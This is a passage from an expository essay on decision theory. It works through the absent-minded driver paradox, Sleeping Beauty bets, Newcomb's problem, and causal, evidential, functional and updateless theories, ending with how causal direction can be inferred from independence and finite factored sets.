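This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. If he could tell the intersections apart, he would get 4, which is 8/3 more.

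Suppose he adopts this plan and reaches an intersection. In 300 such trips, he would reach the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. He now reconsiders his rule, assuming that a new rule would apply at both intersections. Its value is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − p) + p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 9/5, compared with 8/5 for the original plan. He wants to exit more often than he planned, even though his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an intersection. But if he followed the new rule on every trip, his average payoff would be only 1.

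Piccione and Rubinstein also look for a rule that he wouldn't want to revise in this way. The only such rule is to drive on with probability 4/9, but that gives him an average payoff of just 1.19.

The best p is still not 2/3 if the probability of 3/5 is allowed to vary with p. That probability came from the old plan, and a different rule would change how often he reaches the second intersection. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, replaces it with 1/(1 + p). The value is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53.

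This formula equals 2U(p)/(1 + p), where 1 + p is the average number of intersections per trip. It averages the payoff over intersections instead of trips. A trip with zero payoff has one intersection and every other trip has two, so each nonzero payoff counts twice. If he exits slightly more often than planned, he hardly changes his average payoff per trip but shortens the average trip, so the formula gives a higher value. A reader made the same point about double counting in a comment on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009).

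### Changing one act at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. In their analysis, the driver controls only what he does at the intersection he has reached. He should therefore treat what he does at the other intersection as fixed, even though he expects to use the same rule there.

Suppose he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he exits now, he gets 0 if this is the first intersection and 4 if it is the second, which averages 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he drives on, he gets 2 on average if this is the first and 1 if it is the second, which averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

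No other rule passes this test. If he drove on less than 2/3 of the time at the other intersection, he would prefer to drive on now for certain, and if he drove on more often than that, he would prefer to exit.

| Calculation | Best probability of driving on | Value he expects | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| At an intersection, changing both acts, with 3/5 fixed | 1/3 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
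| At an intersection, changing both acts, with the probability changing too | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| At an intersection, changing only the current act | Any | 1.60 | 1.33 if he keeps to 2/3 |

The result doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. The slope of U(p) is 4 − 6p, which we can split up by intersection:

4 − 6p = 1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3).

The driver reaches the first intersection with probability 1, and driving on there instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3p. He reaches the second with probability p, and driving on there loses him 3. At the best plan, p = 2/3, the slope of his expected payoff is zero, so the gain and loss cancel when weighted by these probabilities. When he is at an intersection, he weights the same gain and loss by 3/5 and 2/5, which are in the same ratio as 1 and 2/3, so they cancel again. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a general version of this result and credit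 discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also finds that the driver's apparent reason to abandon his plan is no real danger.

Schwarz objects that an indifferent driver has no positive reason to drive on with probability 2/3 rather than any other. The driver is also indifferent only if he is confident that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and it isn't clear why he should be confident of that. The best answer is that he made the plan in the bar and remembers it. The calculation at the intersection then gives him no reason to change the plan, though it couldn't have given him a reason to adopt it.

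Schwarz also claims that no rule would pass the test if the first exit led to a motel worth 1. This appears to be an error. The best plan in that case is to drive on with probability 1/2. If the driver holds the probability of driving on in the other act fixed at 1/2, exiting and driving on are both worth 2, so the driver is again indifferent.

One weakness of the test is that bad plans can pass it too. Suppose an absent-minded academic receives the same form twice and can't remember whether he has already filled one in. Ticking "yes" on both is worth 10, ticking "no" on both is worth 5, and mixed answers are worth nothing. If he expects to tick "no" on the other form, he should tick "no" on this one, because he can't get from 5 to 10 by changing only one answer.

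Dai asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out. This would also solve the problem with the forms. The agent doesn't need to assign a probability to being at one intersection or the other, but it has to evaluate together all the acts that come from the same reasoning.

### Counting trips or counting intersections

The probability of 3/5 is open to dispute. Piccione and Rubinstein consider an alternative in which the driver first divides his belief among the possible trips, then divides each trip's share among its intersections. If he follows the best plan, a third of his trips end at the first exit. The other two-thirds include both intersections, so he splits that probability equally between them. His probability of being at the first intersection is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

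The same question comes up in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory between the two wakings. Thirders say her probability for heads when she wakes should be 1/3, and halfers say 1/2. The thirders' way of counting gives the driver's 3/5, and the halfers' gives 2/3.

Schwarz shows that the paradox disappears for a halfer who evaluates the same rule at both intersections and lets his probabilities change with the rule. Each trip then counts once, so the calculation gives the original 4p − 3p². However, if a halfer follows the best plan, keeps his 2/3 probability of being at the first intersection, and varies only the current act, exiting is worth 4/3 and driving on is worth 5/3. The driver's probabilities must therefore fit his view of which acts he is varying.

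Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet with the same structure. In its Sleeping Beauty version, each time Beauty wakes she can accept a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer expects to gain 5 cents from a single bet. But she will get the offer twice after tails, so if she always accepts, she loses 45 cents per experiment on average. She can avoid this by realising that she will accept either every time or never, and therefore counting the loss after tails as $2.

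*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that in games where payoffs add up across awakenings, thirders who follow causal decision theory get the highest payoff they could have planned for in advance, while halfers who follow it may not. This favours thirding if Beauty reasons causally about one awakening at a time, but it leaves open what she should believe if she reasons another way. According to Schwarz's later paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, combining halfing or thirding with evidential or causal decision theory gives four different solutions to the driver's problem.

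### Planning without a pointer

In the bar, the driver can work out the best plan without any belief about where he is on the highway. To carry it out, he only needs to recognise that he has reached an intersection. This gives him a coarse pointer, which picks out a kind of decision but not a particular one. If he couldn't recognise intersections, he would drive past both exits, just as Perry's professor stays in his chair. To re-evaluate the plan on the way, he must also assign a probability to each intersection he could be at and settle which acts he is varying. The paradox comes from combining these badly.

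The driver's problem can arise without bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone might remember every intersection and still fail to work out that he has reached the seventeenth. An organisation that gives the same simple instructions to agents in different places faces a similar problem. Spohn (2025), in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, argues that the puzzle is about indexical belief, and arises because the driver can think of his two possible positions only in indexical terms that don't distinguish them.

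Whether the best plan and the best act agree depends on what the agent can rule out at each decision. The driver can't tell the intersections apart at either one, so they form a single group. But someone else might recognise the first intersection when he is there, yet be unable to rule it out when he is at the second. Board shows in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that the best plan can fail Aumann, Hart and Perry's test when information doesn't divide decisions neatly into groups. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* recommends avoiding the paradox by describing decision problems so that no group contains two decisions on the same path.

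Computer scientists have since extended these ideas to larger problems. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a general form of the thirder's probability of being at a particular decision h, when h belongs to a group I that the agent can't tell apart:

P(h | I) = P(h) / Fr(I).

Here P(h) is the probability of reaching h under the agent's current strategy, and Fr(I) is the expected number of times he will reach a decision in the group. For the driver, P(h) is 1 and Fr(I) is 5/3, so the formula gives 3/5. If an agent can never reach the same group twice, Fr(I) is the probability of reaching the group, and the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning. So an academic who can tell Monday from Friday can use the causal model without facing the driver's problem.

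*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) compares two kinds of equilibrium for agents who can't distinguish some of their decisions. In an evidential equilibrium, the agent uses the best rule for each group of indistinguishable decisions, holding the rules for the other groups fixed. A causal equilibrium only requires that no small change to the rule would improve the result to a first approximation. For the driver, both give 2/3. For the academic with two forms, the only evidential equilibrium is always ticking "yes", but there are three causal ones: always ticking "yes" (worth 10), never ticking it (worth 5), and ticking it with probability 1/3 (worth 3.33).

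A game with several players may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing only his own. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that determining whether one exists is computationally hard. Removing every chance event outside the players' control makes the games no easier to solve.

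## The decision procedure as a variable

The absent-minded driver does best when he evaluates together all the acts that come from the same reasoning. Some decision theorists think every agent should do this. They give the causal model a variable for the agent's decision procedure, the rule or computation that produces her acts, and intervene on that variable instead of on an act at a particular time. They do this mainly because of cases in which somebody has already worked out what the agent will do.

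### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that she would take only box B. He has since left.

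In an ordinary causal model, the agent's predisposition affects both her act and the prediction. Intervening on the act removes the arrow into it and does not change the prediction. If box B is full with probability p, taking only box B is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

Now suppose the common cause is her decision procedure, and she intervenes on its output. This determines her act and also affects the prediction, which matches the output 99% of the time.

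- If the output is "take only box B", she expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars.
- If the output is "take both", she expects 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars.

Conditioning on the act gives the same two figures, so an evidential theorist also takes one box. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a case where the two approaches disagree. Most people who chew gum have a gene that makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk in both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene. An evidential theorist may avoid gum for that reason. Someone who intervenes on her decision procedure chews it, as a causal theorist would, because whether she has the gene doesn't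 depend on what her procedure recommends.

Yudkowsky argues that even a causal theorist should see a difference between the two cases. Before the predictor examined her, she would bind herself to take only box B, because this would cause him to fill it, but she would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum.

The book-review case resembles the gum case, since the academic's character influences his answer but nobody predicts that answer. Setting the output of his procedure to "accept" leaves his probability of being diligent at 0.4, so accepting is still worth 4 and declining 5.

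### Timeless decision theory

To explain how a causal model can include a computation, Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both down to the last transistor, but you haven't done the multiplication and know only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168. You should think the two answers equally likely, but expect both screens to show the same one.

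An ordinary causal model can't represent this. The calculators may have a common cause, such as the factory that made them, but you already know everything about their physical state that the factory could have affected. The Causal Markov Condition then implies that the two screens are independent, so the probability that both show 669,186 would be 1/4. The correct probability is 1/2. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the output of the computation, with an arrow to each screen. The variable represents uncertainty about what follows logically from what you know, and this uncertainty behaves as if it were about a common cause. He doesn't think that the number physically affects the screens.

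He then treats an agent's decision as the output of a computation. Andy is an uploaded human, so his mind runs on a computer and experimenters can copy it exactly. They copy him at 7:00, run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fill box B if the copy takes only that box. The real Andy chooses at 8:00. Like the two calculators, Andy and his copy run the same computation, so a single variable has arrows to both choices. The timeless decision procedure picks the output of this variable that has the best expected result, and Andy gets the million.

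Yudkowsky's main argument against causal decision theory concerns Bob, who has watched a thousand people play and has correctly predicted from each person's choice what they would find in box B. When his own turn comes, Bob switches to a model in which his choice is not evidence about what the box contains. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case. A causal theorist can answer that Bob was forecasting before and is now choosing. The theorist can add that the right test would be to have some outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the button for Bob, and that taking both boxes would pay more in that test. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment can settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about the consequences of acts that nobody performs.

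### A timeless view of choice

Yudkowsky's closing chapter extends the argument of "Timeless Control" from events to computations. In a variant of Newcomb's problem taken from Martin Gardner, box B contains a large number, and the agent wins the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime if and only if he expected her to take one box. She cannot change whether the number is prime, but Yudkowsky replies that she cannot change her own decision either, because a computation has only one output. He proposes that decision theorists talk about determining outcomes instead of changing them.

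An agent who compares her options therefore imagines several outputs for a computation that can have only one. All but one of the worlds she considers are logically impossible, though she doesn't yet know which one is possible. Yudkowsky considers a causal theorist's reasoning worse, because when she imagines Andy taking one box while his copy takes two, she can already see that the same computation would have to give two different answers.

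He also wants a model with no special place for the observer. Andy and an onlooker can use the same diagram and the same probabilities. The diagram contains no "now", and the output of a computation has no date, unlike "accepts on Monday". But the timeless procedure chooses an output for the computation that is "currently executing", so Andy still has to recognise which variable is his. He doesn't need to locate himself more precisely than that. His copy hears the same recording and can't tell that it is a copy, but one variable governs both, so neither has to work out which of the two he is.

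### A variable for each observation

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a more precise version. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G her graph and x what she has observed. She chooses the act a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)],

where V is the value of the result and FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her own model that stands for the output of her procedure, given those inputs. The model thus has a variable for what she will conclude from that very model. This isn't a vicious circle, because she needs only the variable and not its value.

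After observing y instead of x, a causal theorist conditions on y, while a functional theorist intervenes on FDT(P, G, y) instead of FDT(P, G, x). The functional theorist uses her observation to choose which variable to intervene on, not to revise her beliefs about how she came to observe it.

This matters if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills box B if and only if he predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose she sees them full. Causal and evidential theorists take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A functional theorist considers what her procedure should output for someone who sees two full boxes. Assume she would take both boxes if she found box B empty.

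- If the procedure recommends one box, she is shown a full box B with probability 0.99 and gets the million. Otherwise she finds it empty and takes $1,000. The expected value is 990,010 dollars.
- If the procedure recommends both boxes, she sees a full box B only when the predictor errs. The expected value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, although she can see that taking it would cost her nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a case from Derek Parfit has the same structure. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is there. Once in town, he has nothing to gain by paying. Many people who think he should pay also think that one should take both transparent boxes.

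Functional theorists sometimes side with causal theorists against evidential ones. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an evidential theorist pays, while causal and functional theorists refuse. If the probability of termites is r, being someone who pays costs her an extra 1,000(1 − r) dollars on average and doesn't make termites any less likely.

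### Choosing the whole map in advance

A functional theorist as described so far chooses one output at a time, for the observation she has now. An updateless theorist chooses a policy, which specifies an output for every possible observation, and evaluates it with the probabilities she had before observing anything. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares say they also prefer to choose among policies, although their formula does not compare policies.

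We can see the difference if one of the academic's two forms is blue and the other green, because his procedure then has a separate output for each colour. If he expects to tick "no" on the green form and chooses only his output for blue, he should tick "no" on the blue form too, because mixed answers are worth nothing. If he chooses both outputs together, he ticks "yes" on both forms and gets the best result.

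In many decisions it makes no difference whether an agent updates. Let s be the hidden state, o the observation and g the policy. If the policy doesn't affect which observation she gets, and the result depends only on what she does after that observation, the policy is worth

Σ P(s, o) × V(s, o, g(o)),

summed over states and observations. She can choose the best act for each o separately. Conditioning on o divides all the terms for that observation by P(o), which is the same for every act, so it can't change which act is best. Updating matters when someone has predicted what she would do after seeing o, because her policy then affects whether she sees it.

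How an agent treats past acts can also matter. An updateless academic uses Monday's probabilities throughout, so he doesn't count his acceptance as evidence that he is diligent. If he has no first page on Wednesday, he withdraws as planned, even if his character influenced his answer and carrying on would be better.

### Spohn's earlier decision

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) defends one-boxing without using variables for abstract computations. He had argued for two-boxing since 1976, on the ground that one can't help it if a predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to think this answer was self-pitying and wrong.

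Spohn's reflexive decision graphs separate an act from the decision that causes it. The decision variable stands for the agent's whole state of mind, including her beliefs, desires and the intention they lead to. It is an ordinary event with a date, like the academic's resolution on Monday to write his review. In Newcomb's problem, Spohn draws one arrow from this decision to the act and another to the prediction. An agent who cares about consequences should decide to take one box if that decision causes the predictor to fill it. If we leave the decision out of the graph, we need what Spohn calls a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction. This arrow represents only their common cause, although it looks like backward causation.

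Eells had drawn a different graph, in which some unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. On this graph, an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she takes both boxes. The two graphs differ in whether the predictor responds to the decision itself or to an earlier factor.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire asks for an intention by midnight, so the agent has to decide early. Spohn thinks that someone who has really decided by then will drink the toxin without reconsidering, and that it is rational to decide this way. Newcomb's problem is harder for him, because the agent may hear of the boxes only after the predictor has left. He suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this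 may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious, because an agent who finds that she has no such commitment can't acquire one in time, and his argument gives her no reason to take one box.

### Sorting theories by their targets

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts these theories into a common notation. A mechanised graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its other causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D*. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from D* to the mechanism of the prediction because an accurate predictor responds to the agent's rule.

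This arrangement also removes a loop from the transparent version. If the prediction depended on the act, and the agent saw the prediction before acting, each would cause the other. An agent who took one box only when box B was empty would make every prediction false. If the prediction depends on her rule instead, the graph has no cycle, and the predictor can accurately predict what she would do if she saw a full box.

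MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by two criteria. The first is whether the agent chooses the act D and conditions on her observations, or chooses the rule D* and ignores them. The second is whether she conditions on her choice, intervenes on it in a physical model, or intervenes on it in a "logical" model. The difference between physical and logical models matters when two players with identical source code must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Intervening on one player's rule in a physical model changes only what her own copy of the code does, while in a logical model it changes what every copy does, including her twin's.

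| Theory | Quantity she maximises | Opaque box B | Transparent box B | Against her twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U given D, observations] | One box | Both | Cooperates |
| Causal | E[U given do(D), observations] | Both | Both | Defects |
| Updating functional | The same, in a logical model | One box | Both | Cooperates |
| Updateless evidential | E[U given D*] | One box | One box | Cooperates |
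| Updateless causal | E[U given do(D*)] | One box | One box | Defects |
| Functional | The same, in a logical model | One box | One box | Cooperates |

An updateless causal theorist takes one box without any logical variables, because her rule is a physical thing that the predictor has examined. Her position is close to Spohn's and also requires the rule to have been in place before the prediction. Only the twin case requires the more unusual kind of intervention. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat functional theorists as choosing a whole rule, so their classification omits the difference that the blue and green forms illustrate.

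The theories also differ in how much an agent must know about her own position.

| Theory | What she sets | What she must know about her position |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The current act | Which act is current and what she has observed |
| Spohn's reflexive theory | The decision behind the act | Whether that decision comes before the prediction |
| Timeless | The output of a computation | Which computation she is running |
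| Functional, choosing one output | The output for one observation | Which procedure she is running and what she observes now |
| Updateless | The whole policy | Which procedure she is running, and what she observes when she has to act |

Like the driver in the bar, an updateless agent can choose her policy without knowing which situation she is in, but she needs her current observation to carry it out.

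### If a computation had a different output

The academic can work out what follows from do(A=1) because his model has an equation for every variable that depends on A. No comparable set of equations exists for computations. 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world, and mathematicians have no agreed way to say what else would be different if it were 3159. The same problem arises in saying what else would be different if a decision procedure that in fact recommends one box recommended two.

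Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They avoid the difficulty in their formula by assuming that the agent already has a graph of what depends on her procedure. They say that how she could discover that graph is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. MacDermott and colleagues agree that functional theorists can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what she needs to know. She could in principle test the effects of a physical intervention by randomly assigning acts or rules to people like herself, but nobody knows how to assign a different output to a computation.

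Yudkowsky and Soares show that it doesn't help the agent to ask what would happen if she used a different procedure, even though she could have used one. The predictor has examined the procedure she actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that procedure behaved like the other one, which is the original problem again.

They also reply that people reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may turn out to be impossible, such as the falsity of the twin prime conjecture. An agent needs only enough of this ability to judge how a prediction of her act would differ if she decided differently. This is reassuring about ordinary cases, where most people can tell when someone has anticipated them, but it doesn't show that the difficult cases have a correct answer.

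Defenders of functional decision theory often add that causal theorists consider impossible situations too. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* disputes this, arguing that a causal theorist holds fixed how things depend on her act but not the initial conditions that determined it, so she never has to imagine performing one act when the past determined another. This is a fair defence of some versions of causal decision theory, but it is harder to apply to the do-operator, which leaves everything upstream of an act unchanged. Ahmed's bets trouble causal theorists for this reason. Still, the do-operator gives a definite answer even when it describes something impossible, which functional theorists can't yet guarantee.

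MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem with updateless evidential decision theory. An agent who follows it conditions on her decision rule, so she needs only probabilities and no account of logical intervention. They think she would disagree with a functional decision theorist only in cases that philosophers consider questionable, such as those resembling the gum case, and that her theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory.

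### When two systems run the same procedure

A functional theorist must also decide which other systems share her procedure. Two calculators of different design can compute the same sum, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to copy the agent's mind. Yudkowsky's example is the young Gauss, who knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. On Yudkowsky's account, two computations can share a variable if each output of one implies the same output of the other. If the agent isn't sure that they match, she can add a variable that represents which computation the predictor is running.

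This works for calculators because everyone agrees on what a calculator is for and which marks on its screen stand for which numbers. People's procedures are harder to identify. Suppose a second academic gets the same invitation on the same Monday. The first writes out expected values, the second decides by feel, and they agree nine times in ten. They might share a procedure that sometimes misfires, or they might have two procedures that tend to agree, and the record of their answers would be the same in both cases. If each man's result depended on the other's answer, a functional theorist would need to know which was true, because one man's output determines the other's only if they share a procedure.

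Predictors raise the same difficulty. A prediction made by simulating the agent in detail depends on her decision procedure, while one based on her handwriting presumably doesn't, even if both methods are right 99% of the time. Many possible predictors fall between these two, each using more information about how she thinks than the last. A functional theorist has to say where in this series, or how gradually, the prediction starts to depend on the agent's decision. An evidential theorist doesn't have to answer this, because she needs only the predictor's accuracy.

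The gum case shows how much can depend on this. Yudkowsky assumes that the gene affects which computation a person runs but not what any computation outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar assumption about a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, and they must also assume that the agent doesn't know her own desires. They conclude that the smoking case is confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

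### Is the advice any good?

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to what functional theorists would actually do. One example is a man who is sure that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and was also a functional theorist. If their shared procedure had recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So he has a child. To a causal theorist this is a plain mistake, because the man already exists whatever he decides, and having the child only makes him miserable.

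The agent with two full boxes is in a similar position. Yudkowsky and Soares defend her in several ways. Causal and evidential theorists would both bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000, and an agent who reliably acts as if she had bound herself does as well as one who did. An evidential theorist would also pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B, and it seems odd that a rational agent should want to know less. Their main argument is that functional theorists end up with more money, averaging $990,010 in the transparent version against $11,000 for people who take both boxes.

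A causal theorist can instead compare only people who are looking at two full boxes. Those who take both get $1,001,000, and those who take one get $1,000,000. The first comparison favours being the kind of agent who leaves the extra $1,000, and the second favours taking it. Two-boxers have also long argued that the predictor rewards irrationality, as he might reward people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that he doesn't care how people reach a decision, only what he expects them to do. This distinguishes the problem from the alphabetical case, but it doesn't settle whether an agent who already sees the million should still try to influence whether it is there.

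Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He separates his reasons for thinking the theory is wrong from his explanation of why it has had little success in academic philosophy. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also notes that many people in the online rationality community take the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists do not. The blog post on counterpossibles criticizes the theory both for being too vague to give advice and for giving terrible advice. Both criticisms can be true if they apply to different cases. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the description of the predictor specifies what he responds to, so the theory's advice is clear enough to dispute. In the case of two academics who think somewhat alike, a functional theorist has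 to supply the graph before the theory can give advice.

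## Why influence runs from act to consequence

The direction of an arrow in a causal model doesn't depend on which day is the present, just as a map can show which way a one-way street runs without showing where the driver is. The arrow from accepting on Monday to writing on Friday runs from the earlier act to the later one, whether today is the Sunday before both or the Saturday after.

The academic needs the arrows to point the right way, and the probabilities of his character, answer and writing don't determine their direction. The factorisation P(S) × P(A | S) × P(W | A, S) starts with his character. The same joint probability also equals P(W) × P(A | W) × P(S | A, W), which starts with his writing on Friday and reverses every arrow. Both graphs give the same forecasts but different results for interventions. On the original graph, do(W=1) leaves the probability that he is diligent at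 0.4. On the reversed graph, it raises that probability to 1, as if writing on Friday could produce the character he had before Monday.

Some people try to rule out the reversed graph using patterns of statistical independence. Others appeal to entropy or to how agents are built.

### Patterns of independence

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach noted an asymmetry in how events are correlated. If a man's character makes him late with reviews for two journals, then once we know his character, learning about one delay doesn't help us predict the other. An earlier event often screens off correlated events from each other in this way, but it is rare for only a later event to do so.

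The academic's answer is a common effect of his character and mood, which are independent of each other. Among men who accept with a mood number below 0.3, 40% are diligent. All those who accept with a higher number are diligent, because a dilatory man would have declined. So once we know that he accepted, his mood is evidence about his character. If the arrows ran from his answer to his character and mood, we would expect the two to be correlated before we knew his answer and independent afterwards. We can therefore identify both arrows into A from the statistics.

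They also rule out an arrow from his writing back to his answer. His mood and his writing are dependent, since a diligent man whose mood number is above 0.9 declines and so writes nothing. If his answer depended on his writing, and his mood affected only his answer, his mood would be independent of whether he writes. But all this requires data on his mood. With data only on character, answer and writing, each variable is directly linked to the other two, so there are no independences to test, and the reversed graph fits as well as the original.

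In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky applied the same idea to whole moments. Suppose we have three frames of a film, each with two variables, and don't know which way to run it. If causation runs from left to right, the left frame produces each middle variable separately. Once we know the left frame, we can't learn anything more about one middle variable from the other. But the two middle variables jointly produce the right frame, so once we know that frame, we may be able to learn about one from the other. For example, if the right frame contains only their sum, we can work out either variable from the other.

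A reader replied with a counterexample. Someone spends the money in two bank accounts on two windows of equal mass, and vandals break both. Some of the glass falls indoors and the rest outdoors. The two bank balances don't determine the mass of a window, because the price of glass matters too, so the mass of one window is informative about the other. The two piles of glass do determine it, so Yudkowsky's test implies that the broken glass caused the purchase. Adding the price of glass to the first frame avoids this wrong answer, but then neither direction shows any dependence and the test gives no answer. The test works only if the first frame includes everything that the two middle variables have in common and still leaves them some independent variation.

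Pearl suggested that the usual agreement between statistical order and physical time may come from how people choose their variables rather than from physical reality. He and Verma speculated that evolution favoured descriptions that help us predict the future over ones that help us explain the past.

### Finite factored sets

These tests start with variables that someone has already chosen. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) proposes starting with only a finite set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Any way of sorting the outcomes into groups then counts as a variable. Pearl's basic methods work poorly with so many variables because some completely determine others.

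Garrabrant's theory uses four definitions.

- A factorisation is a set of variables, each with at least two values, such that choosing a value for every one of them picks out exactly one outcome. Its members are factors.
- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value.
- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history. It is strictly before Y if Y's history also contains something else.

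He proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

We can try this on a smaller version of the review case. Suppose that 40% of academics are diligent and the rest are dilatory. Diligent academics usually accept and dilatory ones usually decline, but everyone acts out of character one time in five and does the reverse.

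| Outcome | Character | Acts in character? | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diligent | Yes | Accepts | 0.32 |
| 1 | Diligent | No | Declines | 0.08 |
| 2 | Dilatory | Yes | Declines | 0.48 |
| 3 | Dilatory | No | Accepts | 0.12 |

A set of four outcomes has four factorisations. One has a single factor, the complete outcome, and each of the others uses two of the three middle columns. The two factors must be independent. Character and answer are dependent, because 80% of diligent men accept and only 20% of dilatory men do. Acting in character and answer are also dependent, because 40% of those who act in character accept, compared with 60% of those who don't. Character and acting in character are independent, so they are the only pair that fits. The history of the answer contains both factors, while the history of character contains only character. This places character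 strictly before the answer without using any dates.

The single-factor version also fits these numbers, but it makes the independence of the two columns a coincidence. If we assume that it isn't a coincidence, we can reach the same order without choosing a factorisation:

1. Whether he acts in character, together with his answer, fixes his character. So every factor in the history of his character is in the history of one of these two.
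2. Character and acting in character are orthogonal, so the histories of these two share no factor.
3. The history of the answer must therefore contain the whole history of his character. By the same reasoning it contains the history of acting in character, so character is strictly before the answer.

The argument depends on the assumption about coincidences. If exactly half of all academics were diligent, the answer would also be independent of acting in character, and the same argument would imply that the answer comes before the character.

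In this sense of "before", a less detailed variable always comes before a more detailed one that determines it, even if it occurs later in time. Suppose the academic sends an email accepting on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague hears only that he accepted. What she hears comes before the exact wording of his email in this order. But changing what she hears would not change the email, so an agent can't work out what he is able to influence from this order alone.

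### Adding the calendar

Dates can supply the arrows that independence leaves open. Stern has worked out what follows if we assume that causes always come before their effects. On this assumption, we can find out what causes what from probabilities and dates alone, without considering interventions:

- An earlier variable X is a direct cause of Y if the two are still correlated for some way of holding fixed everything else that comes before Y.
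- X is a total cause of Y, meaning that intervening on X would change Y's probability overall, if the two are correlated for some way of holding fixed everything before X.

A direct cause is not always a total cause. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they can also prevent it by preventing pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled out exactly, the pills would be a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause.

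In the review case, character is dated before the answer, and the answer before the writing. Among diligent men, those who accept write the review and those who decline don't, so accepting is a total cause of writing. The reversed graph is impossible because its arrows run backward in time, from Friday to Monday.

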